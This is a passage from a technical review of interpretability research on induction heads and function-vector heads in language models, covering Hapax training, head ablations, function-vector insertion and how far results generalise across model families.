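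Singh and colleagues' last experiment was a better test because it used the three parts to study a separate question, how the training data affects when the circuit forms. Increasing the number of different characters or labels delayed the formation of the whole circuit. When they isolated the parts, they found that more characters slowed down matching but not copying, while more labels slowed down copying but not matching. If their division of the circuit had been arbitrary, both changes might well have slowed down both parts. After reporting the result, they explained that each part needs more precision when it has more items to tell apart. They also suggested that researchers could use the isolated parts, which learn much faster, to predict how a full model will behave without a long training run. This would be an advance prediction if someone recorded it before training the full model.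 *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies the related question of which properties of natural text determine when the heads form.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simpler test of this kind. The researchers reduced the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities and saw that three of them, which together make up an induction head, grew larger than the rest. They then retrained the model with only those three free to change, and the head still formed, slightly faster than before. They had picked the three after looking at the first run, but the second run could have gone differently. If the other 16 quantities had been helping the head to form, holding them fixed would have slowed it down or stopped it.

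Both studies used artificial tasks that an induction head can solve. They provide evidence about what such a head needs to form, but they cannot show how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on it, because the tasks gave the model nothing else to do.

### Training a model without credit for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, addressed that question by training a language model in a way that rewarded induction heads much less. Yin and Steinhardt had found that induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but correlated, and that some heads with high induction scores early in training later become function-vector heads. This suggested to Şahin and colleagues that induction heads might be a necessary stage in developing other abilities, even if the finished model hardly uses them. Removing the heads from the finished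 model would not reveal such a dependence.

The method is called Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on every token. Hapax leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" are left out, because "The cat" and "cat sat" are repeats. The second "The" still counts, because an induction head could not have predicted it. The model still reads every token, but it is not trained to predict the repeats. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

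Şahin and colleagues trained a Hapax model and an ordinary model, each with about a billion parameters, on the same data. They first checked that the method had weakened copying. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. According to the project's web page, 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model had an induction score above 80%, compared with one in the Hapax model. They also trained a control model for which they excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the Hapax model's was 13.3%. The loss of copying was therefore due to which tokens they excluded, not just how many.

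They then tested the models on 34 tasks that call for an answer the model has to produce for itself, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may turn up among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran the tests twice, the second time leaving out any example that shared the correct answer:

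| | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Tasks with a significant difference | Hapax model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 22 | 13 |
| Answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 28 | 26 |

These figures come from the final version of the paper, for the EMNLP 2026 conference. An earlier version counted 13 of 21 tasks in the first test and 24 of 25 in the second. The ordinary model lost more than five percentage points when the answer could not appear in the examples, so some of its apparent success had come from copying. In the second test, the two models also acquired the ability at about the same point in training, and the Hapax model did so without the sudden jump.

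On token-loss difference, the ordinary model showed the usual jump, while the Hapax model's score got worse over training and ended below zero. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only tokens that an induction head could not have predicted. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues set out to explain is therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

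### How strong the Hapax result is

The idea that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general had been public since March 2022, more than three years before Hapax. Şahin and colleagues could not have shaped it to fit their models, and if it was right, weakening induction heads throughout training should have impaired in-context learning broadly. The experiment was therefore a more demanding test than the one with smeared-key models, where several accounts implied the same result. But Olsson and colleagues never predicted what would happen to few-shot accuracy in a model with weak induction heads. They chose token-loss difference as their measure and explained how it differed from few-shot learning. Later researchers inferred from their paper the prediction that Hapax contradicts.

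Şahin and colleagues also had some freedom in how they analyzed their results. The result looks much better for Hapax when the correct answer never appears in the examples. They had good reason to prefer that test, since it rules out copying, but the paper does not make clear whether they planned it before seeing the scores. Still, they report both tests, and an appendix describes variants of the training method that did not work. The test that allows the answer to appear in the examples is enough on its own to show that the ability did not collapse. The main exception in that test was a set of three tasks that use whole sentences, on which the Hapax model scored 9.4% and the ordinary model 39.2%. The Hapax model did better on two of those three tasks when the answer could not appear in the examples.

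The main comparison is between single training runs of two fairly weak models. On word translation, for example, the Hapax model scored 6.1% and the ordinary model 4.3%. Şahin and colleagues also trained two more pairs with different random seeds, and a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters that showed similar trends. These experiments don't show whether the result would hold in a model thousands of times more capable.

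Hapax also weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The heads that remained seem to have done little useful copying, since six of the ten with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the correct token. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. Some untrained heads in later layers then showed a faint induction pattern, and the highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Part of what looks like an induction head may therefore come from a head's random starting weights.

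### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The 2022 paper has supported several claims that are easy to confuse. The narrowest is that induction heads produce the early jump in token-loss difference. Hapax supports this claim because the jump disappeared when copying was suppressed. The smeared-key experiment also supports it, because the jump appeared in a model that would not normally have it. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the fact that the heads and the jump appeared at about the same time.

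The Hapax models learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt on roughly the usual schedule, without going through this jump. This contradicts the claims that the jump is when models acquire in-context learning in general and that they must go through it before they can do such tasks. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax models, and Şahin and colleagues found that these heads remained important for the tasks.

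Whether induction heads do most in-context learning depends on how in-context learning is measured. An induction head could help predict nearly a third of the training tokens in the Hapax experiment, so such heads can easily account for most of the token-loss difference on ordinary text. The claim now looks doubtful for few-shot tasks with new answers. Hapax shows that strong induction heads are not necessary for learning these tasks, but a model whose training doesn't reward copying may learn to do them differently. The experiment therefore leaves open how much an ordinary model uses induction heads once it has them.

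Olsson and colleagues cared most about the claim that induction heads in large models also match tokens with similar meanings, which is harder to settle. Hapax excluded only exact repeats. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that ignored pairs of tokens similar to an earlier pair, which excluded 52.5% of the data. It beat the ordinary model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, or on 16 of 26 when the answer never appeared in the examples. But they judged similarity by the tokens' input embeddings. A head deep in the network could match words by features that earlier layers had computed, and neither version of Hapax would reliably prevent such a head from forming. If these heads account for much of the Hapax model's in-context learning, part of the 2022 idea would survive, but for different heads from the ones researchers find by repeating random tokens.

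## Removing or inserting parts of a trained model

The Hapax experiment did not show how much an ordinary model uses its induction heads once it has them. Researchers can study this more directly through ablation, which removes parts of a trained model. They can also insert an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another to see how its answer changes.

Both methods show cause and effect, but a result from either can still be a post-hoc explanation, because the experimenter can choose the heads, the method and the measure after seeing some results. Trying another combination takes little compute, because it only requires running an existing model on the test prompts again. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations for a single paper.

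A common safeguard is to test an explanation on held-out prompts or tasks, which researchers didn't use to develop it. Suppose a team removes each of a model's attention heads in turn and picks the ten whose removal does the most harm. Some of the ten will be there because of quirks in the prompts the team used, so their measured effect will be too large. New prompts give a fairer estimate, but they don't correct for other choices, such as the measure or the method of removal, unless the team also made those in advance.

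### The first ablations of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from twelve small models with one to six layers. In the models without MLP blocks, nearly all the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads. They did not run this test on their large models. They note that the compute required grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because a larger model has more heads to test and each test takes more compute. At that rate, a model ten times the size needs about 21 times as much compute.

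The method of removal affects which heads appear important. These ablations removed a head's contribution to the content that later heads move, but kept those later heads attending to the same positions as before. A previous-token head matters mainly because it affects where an induction head attends. With attention held fixed, the induction head would still attend to the right position after the previous-token head was removed, so the ablation would show little damage, whereas a full removal would also break the induction head.

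Oddly, removing most of the other heads seemed to increase the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. An ablation that damages the general knowledge would make the model rely more on the context, widening the gap in loss between early and late tokens. They chose the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrarily", but found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

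Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which was also studying induction heads, reported a more demanding test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, his team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised version of what they thought the head was doing. If their description was complete, the model should have performed as well as before. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token, and to whatever followed the current token last time) recovered about 65%. Adding a rule for matching two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. If the team added the second rule because the first fell short, the 65% figure is the better measure of how complete the original description was.

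Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored every head on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

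In one of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the label is "Foo" if a sequence of letters alternates, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly. Removing the top 1% of its induction heads, about ten heads, lowered this to 59.7%, the largest effect of any 1% ablation. Removing ten random heads lowered it to 85.9%. Removing the top 3% lowered it to 51.5%, close to guessing, compared with 79.7% for random heads. On a task with pairs of words, removing the top 1% lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much better the model did with ten examples than with none. For telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% cut Llama-3-8B's improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

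Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only the induction pattern, which is their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the alternating letters to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing the heads did. They concluded that the heads rely on the induction pattern.

Crosbie and Shutova tested Olsson and colleagues' already public hypothesis on models and tasks that had not been used to form it, and it could easily have failed. But the result does not distinguish the hypothesis well from the function-vector account, because Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by their induction scores and did not check whether the same heads also carried function vectors. The blocking experiment has a similar weakness. The blocked tokens included the labels in the examples, and Todd and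 colleagues had found that function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so the blocking would disable those heads too. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

### Inserting a function vector

Unlike ablation, insertion can show that a part is enough to produce a behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, and added each one to prompts that contained a new word and no examples:

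| Model | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

They counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so the last column shows roughly how much of the model's ability the vector reproduces. On 34 more tasks, the vectors gave 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. For comparison, adding GPT-J's average activation for a whole layer gave only 9.5% on the original six tasks.

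Todd and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on prompts with shuffled answers, then tested the vectors on prompts with no examples, where the vectors could have failed. They also tried the vectors in 20 other prompt formats, where GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. However, the tasks used to test the vectors apparently also helped to select the heads, since the selection formula averages over all the tasks.

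One of their experiments comes closer to an advance prediction. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can repeat the first country, name the first country's capital, or repeat the last country. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector for each of these tasks and used them to compute a vector for a fourth, naming the last country's capital:

v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

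Nothing in this formula can be adjusted to fit the result. The computed vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the fourth task and 32% for GPT-J with ten examples in its prompt. The computed vector did better than the extracted one on seven of eight tasks of this kind, though on one of the seven by only one percentage point. It did worse than ordinary prompting on five of the eight, and scored only 7% when the task was to give the antonym of the last word. Todd and colleagues had not said beforehand how many of the eight should work, so it is hard to call the overall result a success or a failure. They concluded that some function vectors can be combined in this way and others cannot.

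Insertion also doesn't show whether a model depends on these heads when it processes examples in the normal way, because a model that responds to an inserted vector might still have other ways of doing the task. Testing for that dependence requires removing the heads.

### Comparing induction heads with function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt removed both kinds of head from the same 12 models and measured few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference. The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

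They gave every head two scores. The induction score comes from the test on repeated random tokens. With r₁ … r₅₀ as the first copy and r′₁ … r′₅₀ as the second, it is

S_I(a) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is head a's attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

The function-vector score uses Todd and colleagues' method. Let p̃ be a prompt with shuffled answers, y the correct answer, and āᵗ the head's average output on intact prompts for task t. Then

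S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := āᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y, and the first term is the same probability with āᵗ in place of the head's output.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

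To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and compared the effect with that of removing random heads.

They also separated the tasks. Of the 37 tasks they took from Todd and colleagues, they randomly assigned 26 to scoring the heads and kept 11 for testing. They added eight new test tasks, which made 19. Four of the new ones were variations on Todd and colleagues' tasks, and the other four tested whether a model can keep track of which items in a text belong together. (Another passage in the paper gives the number of scoring tasks as 37. If that were right, the 11 would not have been held out, but the description of the split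 is the more detailed of the two.)

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. With exclusion, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The findings held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

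They describe exclusion as a second set of experiments, which they ran because the first had not ruled out the overlap as an explanation. They probably did not plan it in advance, but they had a clear reason for it and report both sets of results, so readers can see how much difference it made.

The comparison also favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, so removing high-scoring heads would be expected to reduce few-shot accuracy, which is the test used. The induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. The held-out tasks show that the effect is not specific to the scoring tasks, but they do not remove this advantage. The result for induction heads does not have this problem and is more informative. Removing them while leaving the top function-vector heads in place did not do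 clearly more harm than removing random heads, as it should have if induction heads did most few-shot learning in large models.

### How the metric made the earlier account look confirmed

The ranking was different for token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the account of Olsson and colleagues, whose strongest evidence came from small models, but many of their models had no perceptron blocks and they removed heads differently.

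Yin and Steinhardt think earlier work reached a different conclusion mainly because it used a different metric. Olsson and colleagues called their measure, a difference in token loss, an in-context learning score. Many later readers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, so a drop in the score looked like evidence about few-shot tasks. Researchers who used only that measure could keep confirming that induction heads matter without testing their effect on few-shot accuracy.

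The metric cannot explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, since they measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such findings to the overlap between the two kinds of head, which is plausible because their own ablations without exclusion showed a similar effect. The tasks may also matter. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments with letters and words, the right answer is always one of the labels in the examples, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks include none from that study, so induction heads may still be important for that kind of task.

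### What Yin and Steinhardt tested and what they suggested

Yin and Steinhardt list their findings in a table that marks which ones their experiments support directly and which are conjecture. One supported finding, which led to Hapax, is that some induction heads later become function-vector heads. They tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. They found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads.

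Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some function-vector heads have high induction scores that fall later in training. They prefer the first, that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism and is then replaced by it. The second is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against the second, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. They admit that the first does not explain why other function-vector heads never have high induction scores.

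Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong. Induction heads may have been useful for few-shot tasks at first, or the heads and the accuracy gain may both have depended on something else the model was learning. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop, but they did not predict the result. Hapax later weakened induction heads throughout training, and function-vector heads formed anyway.

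### Writers and cancellers

The studies so far mostly treat a group of heads as a unit. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (June 2026) sorted individual heads by whether they helped or hindered the right answer, then used the sorting to predict what would happen on new prompts.

Each prompt had four examples, each a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 labeled A or B according to a hidden rule. One set of rules used comparisons, such as whether the two numbers add up to more than 7. The other used division, such as whether their sum is divisible by 3. Combining the two sets of rules with three Pythia models gave six settings.

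The study used different prompts for each of three stages:

1. On 192 prompts, it looked for heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. This gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting.
2. On 200 pairs of prompts, it tested each candidate separately. The two prompts in a pair asked the same question but followed different rules. A head became a "writer" if its own effect towards the right answer was at least 5% of the full effect of changing the rule, and a "canceller" if it had an effect of at least that size in the opposite direction. Heads also had to pass a statistical test.
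3. On 500 new prompts, it removed all the writers, all the cancellers, or both, without changing any head's role.

If the roles were real, removing the cancellers should help the model and removing the writers should hurt it. When the study set the heads' outputs to zero, accuracy changed in the expected direction every time. Removing the cancellers raised it by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. But the study also tried replacing the outputs with their averages, and the results for the writers were then quite different:

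| Rules and model size | Intact model | Cancellers set to zero | Cancellers set to average | Writers set to zero | Writers set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410 million | 54.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Comparison, 1 billion | 57.6% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4 billion | 60.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| Division, 410 million | 55.6% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 54.8% | 59.6% |
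| Division, 1 billion | 54.6% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 31.2% | 63.4% |
| Division, 1.4 billion | 56.2% | 59.8% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

The roles predicted the direction of the effect on 500 new prompts in all six settings, which is fairly strong evidence that they were not accidents of the prompts used to assign them. The third stage also tested the removal of a whole group of heads, whereas the second had measured heads one at a time. Their individual effects might not have added up, since other parts of a model can compensate.

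The table shows that the method of removal mattered, which new prompts could not have shown. In the one-billion-parameter model on the division rules, removing the writers cut accuracy by 23.4 points with one method and raised it by 8.8 points with the other. A researcher who had used only the second method would have concluded that the writers were hurting accuracy. The study's other measure, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, was more consistent, falling whenever the writers were removed and rising whenever the cancellers were removed, with both methods.

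A baseline of 50% is also too low for judging the accuracy figures. If all rules and pairs of numbers were equally common, and one label always meant the condition was false, a model that always gave that label would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the division rules. The intact models did no better than that. Some of the gain from removing cancellers could therefore come from the model giving the more common label more often, rather than following the rule better.

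The held-out prompts came from the same generator as the others, so results on them are weak evidence about other tasks, which the study tested separately. Heads kept their roles from one set of rules to the other, but not always on word tasks. Removing the cancellers found on the comparison rules made the 410-million-parameter model worse at antonyms, so those heads were helping on that task. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does in one task rather than a permanent feature of the head. The study also did not choose its heads with Todd and colleagues' procedure, and it does not establish how far the two methods would pick the same ones.

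### Choosing heads from the weights alone

In all these experiments, researchers chose heads by watching how they behaved on prompts. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, chose them using only the model's weights. (This is a different Wang from the author of the study of writers and cancellers.) An attention head adds its output to the residual stream in certain directions, and later heads are sensitive to certain directions. If the two sets of directions line up, the first head can easily affect the second. Wang measures this with a coupling coefficient:

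C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The matrix W determines what the earlier head writes, the matrix R determines what the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head cannot read anything the earlier head writes.

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between its heads, counting links to a later head's queries, keys and values separately. Wang kept the 1,051 links that were unusually strong for their type and distance, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into groups with many links inside each group. This produced five groups, and one, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which Wang had identified separately with random tokens.

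Wang then removed this group by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. The measure was the induction gain, which is the model's average loss on 128 random tokens minus its loss on an exact repeat of them. For comparison, Wang removed random sets of heads with the same number in each layer:

| Heads removed | Number of heads | Share of induction gain lost | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
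| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The comparison with random sets makes this a fairly severe test, since even the most damaging set matched to the whole group reduced the model's induction gain by only 4.9%. The 25 heads that are not main induction heads also matter a great deal together, even though removing the previous-token head alone has almost no effect and removing the other 24 has little. One random set matched to those 24 did more damage than they did (36.1%). Wang explains that the group contains backup parts, which can take over when only some of the others are missing.

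The weights determined which heads belonged together, but Wang chose to test this group because it contained the five known induction heads, and did not test the other four groups. Removing the group was therefore already likely to harm copying at least as much as removing those five heads alone. The map added the other 25 heads, and the fourth row of the table is the best evidence that they were well chosen. A stricter test would use the map to predict what one of the other groups does, and then remove that group.

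The induction gain also measures only copying, so the result does not show whether induction heads or function-vector heads do more for few-shot accuracy. Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, and the controls did not always work as well. In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the gain, almost as much as the chosen group. Wang treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence.

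## Testing on new models and model families

New prompts can show that a result does not depend on the prompts a researcher started with, but it may still depend on the model. Most studies of attention heads therefore report on several models. Researchers use them in three different ways:

- They examine all the models together and describe whatever pattern they find.
- They finish an analysis on one model, then repeat it on others.
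- They develop a claim on some model families, fix the claim and the way they will test it, and only then look at the other families.

A model family is a set of models that share an architecture, training data and training recipe and differ mainly in size. A family is held-out only if researchers fix their claim before looking at that family. Repeating a finished analysis on a new family can come close to this, but if the analysis fails, researchers can still change a threshold or a task and run it again.

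Yin and Steinhardt noticed one pattern after looking at all 12 of their models. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had unusually high function-vector scores, and their heads are also large for models of their size, with outputs of 256 and 128 numbers, compared with 64 to 80 in similar models. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that larger heads lead to stronger function-vector heads. But Llama 2 7B had very low scores, even though it has as many layers and heads as Pythia 6.9B and its heads are the same size. They attributed this to other differences in architecture. The suggestion about head size may be right, but it already has one exception among the models it was based on, and only new models can test it.

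### Why sizes within a family are not independent tests

If something in a family's training data or recipe leads one model to develop a certain kind of head, the family's models of other sizes will probably develop it too. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) points out in *Reading Without a Reader* that the Pythia models were all trained on the same dataset in a fixed order.

The resemblance can extend to individual heads. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models label sentences after seeing examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They describe "reader" heads, which attend to examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels, and "brake" heads, which suppress the label the model saw most recently. They looked for both in four sizes of Qwen3 model by removing heads one at a time. The five strongest readers were in the same layers and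 positions in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, and so were the five strongest brakes. The search covered 640 heads in each model, so two random choices of five heads would match about once in 880 billion tries.

Gao and Gao had not predicted this match and could not tell whether it came from the starting weights, the order of the data or the task. They had written down other predictions before running the four sizes, and they report that several were wrong. For example, they expected the combined effect of the brakes to grow with each increase in size, but it fell from 3.8 nats in the 4-billion-parameter model to 3.3 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Reporting the failures makes the successes more credible. However, the appendix they cite for the predictions contains a table of results, so readers cannot check the original predictions.

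Yin and Steinhardt's study of 12 models shows how much independence matters. They report that in all 12, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Elsewhere they describe the two effects as similar in the smallest model, so the difference there was small at best. Suppose the difference was equally likely to go either way in each model. If the models were independent, the probability that all 12 would go in a direction named in advance would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. But seven of the models are Pythia, four are GPT-2 and one is Llama 2. If models in the same family always gave the same result, there would be only three independent results, and the probability would be (1/2)³, or 1 in 8.

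The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a family of n models stands or falls together with probability s, and that otherwise its members are independent. The probability that all n go in the named direction is then

s/2 + (1 − s)/2ⁿ

Multiplying the results for families of seven, four and one gives:

| Probability that a family stands or falls together | Probability that all 12 models agree by chance |
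|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 330 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 |
| 1 | 1 in 8 |

Even a little dependence removes most of the apparent strength. If nobody specified the direction in advance, all these probabilities double, because agreement in the opposite direction would have looked just as impressive.

The calculation concerns how far the agreement supports a claim about language models in general. It does not cast doubt on the effects in the individual models, which Yin and Steinhardt measured directly. A researcher who predicts only a direction would need five independent held-out families to bring the probability of succeeding by chance below 5%. With a more specific prediction, such as a range for the size of the drop, a single new family could be a demanding test.

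### Grown and looped models

Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method, including ablation with exclusion, to compare induction heads and function-vector heads in models they had trained themselves. Besides ordinary and looped models, they trained a "depth-grown" model, which starts with four layers and repeatedly copies a block of four until it has 36. They found the same split between few-shot performance and token-loss difference as Yin and Steinhardt in all three of their three-billion-parameter models.

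They also had a new finding. When they removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads damaged the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Copying layers seems to spread these heads through the grown model, since 10 of its 12 strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers.

Kapl and colleagues did not state either result beforehand, and they describe the split as "consistent with" the earlier findings. The split is still fairly good evidence for Yin and Steinhardt's account, because the account is older than these models and most of the method came from Yin and Steinhardt's paper. The greater role of induction heads is a discovery that still needs its own test. It appears only at larger ablation fractions, which Kapl and colleagues could specify only after seeing the curves, and they trained just one model of each kind at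 each size.

The three models were also trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. This makes it easier to attribute differences between them to growing or looping, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

### Ordered recall in four families

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested the role of induction heads in recalling a list in order. They used models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model gave each word in the list of coming next, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles.

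They described the recall patterns that several kinds of memory would produce. People who recall a word tend to recall its neighbours on both sides, whereas strict serial recall would favour only the word that came next. But they did not say which pattern they expected, or in which models. Gemma, Qwen and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral favoured the next word. Mistral's base model tended to repeat the same word, and Llama showed almost no preference.

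They then removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores and, for comparison, 100 heads chosen at random from outside the top 300. In the base models, the probability of the next word changed as follows:

| Model | Intact | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
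| Gemma | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

The Qwen and Mistral results fit the idea that induction heads support ordered recall, but the probabilities are tiny. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give each one a probability of 0.2%. Gemma's effect was large, but removing random heads also eliminated most of it. The method of ranking heads may also have worked poorly. The average head in Mistral's base model had an induction score of 0.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, whereas other studies find high scores in just a few heads.

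In a second experiment, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each list followed by its copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task, so Bajaj and colleagues left them out and the experiment covers only two families, Llama and Qwen. The instruction-tuned Llama model predicted the correct next letter 98% of the time with all its heads intact, 90% without 50 random heads, and 28% without 50 of its induction heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 100% without 50 random heads and 0% without 50 induction heads. With 100 heads removed, however, Qwen did worse without the random heads (0%) than without the induction heads (25%). Bajaj and colleagues had not named a number of heads in advance, but they report every number they tried.

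Almost any account would imply that removing induction heads makes a model worse at copying a list. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether induction heads or function-vector heads contribute more to other few-shot tasks.

### Single heads in eight small models

In July 2026, Saldaña Ulloa removed the one head with the highest induction score from each of eight small models. The measure was how well the model completed a repeated sequence, and the comparison was with removing each of 24 random heads. The last column below gives the damage in standard deviations above the average for random heads:

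| Model | Highest induction score | Damage compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.94 | 9.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| OPT-350M | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | −1.5 |

The effect was clear in three models and weak in all three from the GPT-2 family. It was also weak in one OPT model and one Pythia model, so family alone does not explain the difference. Removing the top head did nearly as much damage in Pythia-70M as in Pythia-160M. The effect stands out less in Pythia-70M because removing random heads also did a lot of damage, perhaps because the model has only 48 heads.

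Saldaña Ulloa presents the experiment as a replication of Olsson and colleagues, so the expected direction was clear. But the paper does not specify how many of the eight models had to show the effect for the replication to succeed, and it does not designate any test as confirmatory. An effect in three of the eight models could therefore count as a success or a failure. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits play some causal role in in-context learning.

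The result for GPT-2 small is consistent with the model needing induction heads to copy. Removing its five main induction heads together did serious damage in Wang's experiment, so when only one is removed, the other four can probably make up for it.

### What a failure on a new family shows

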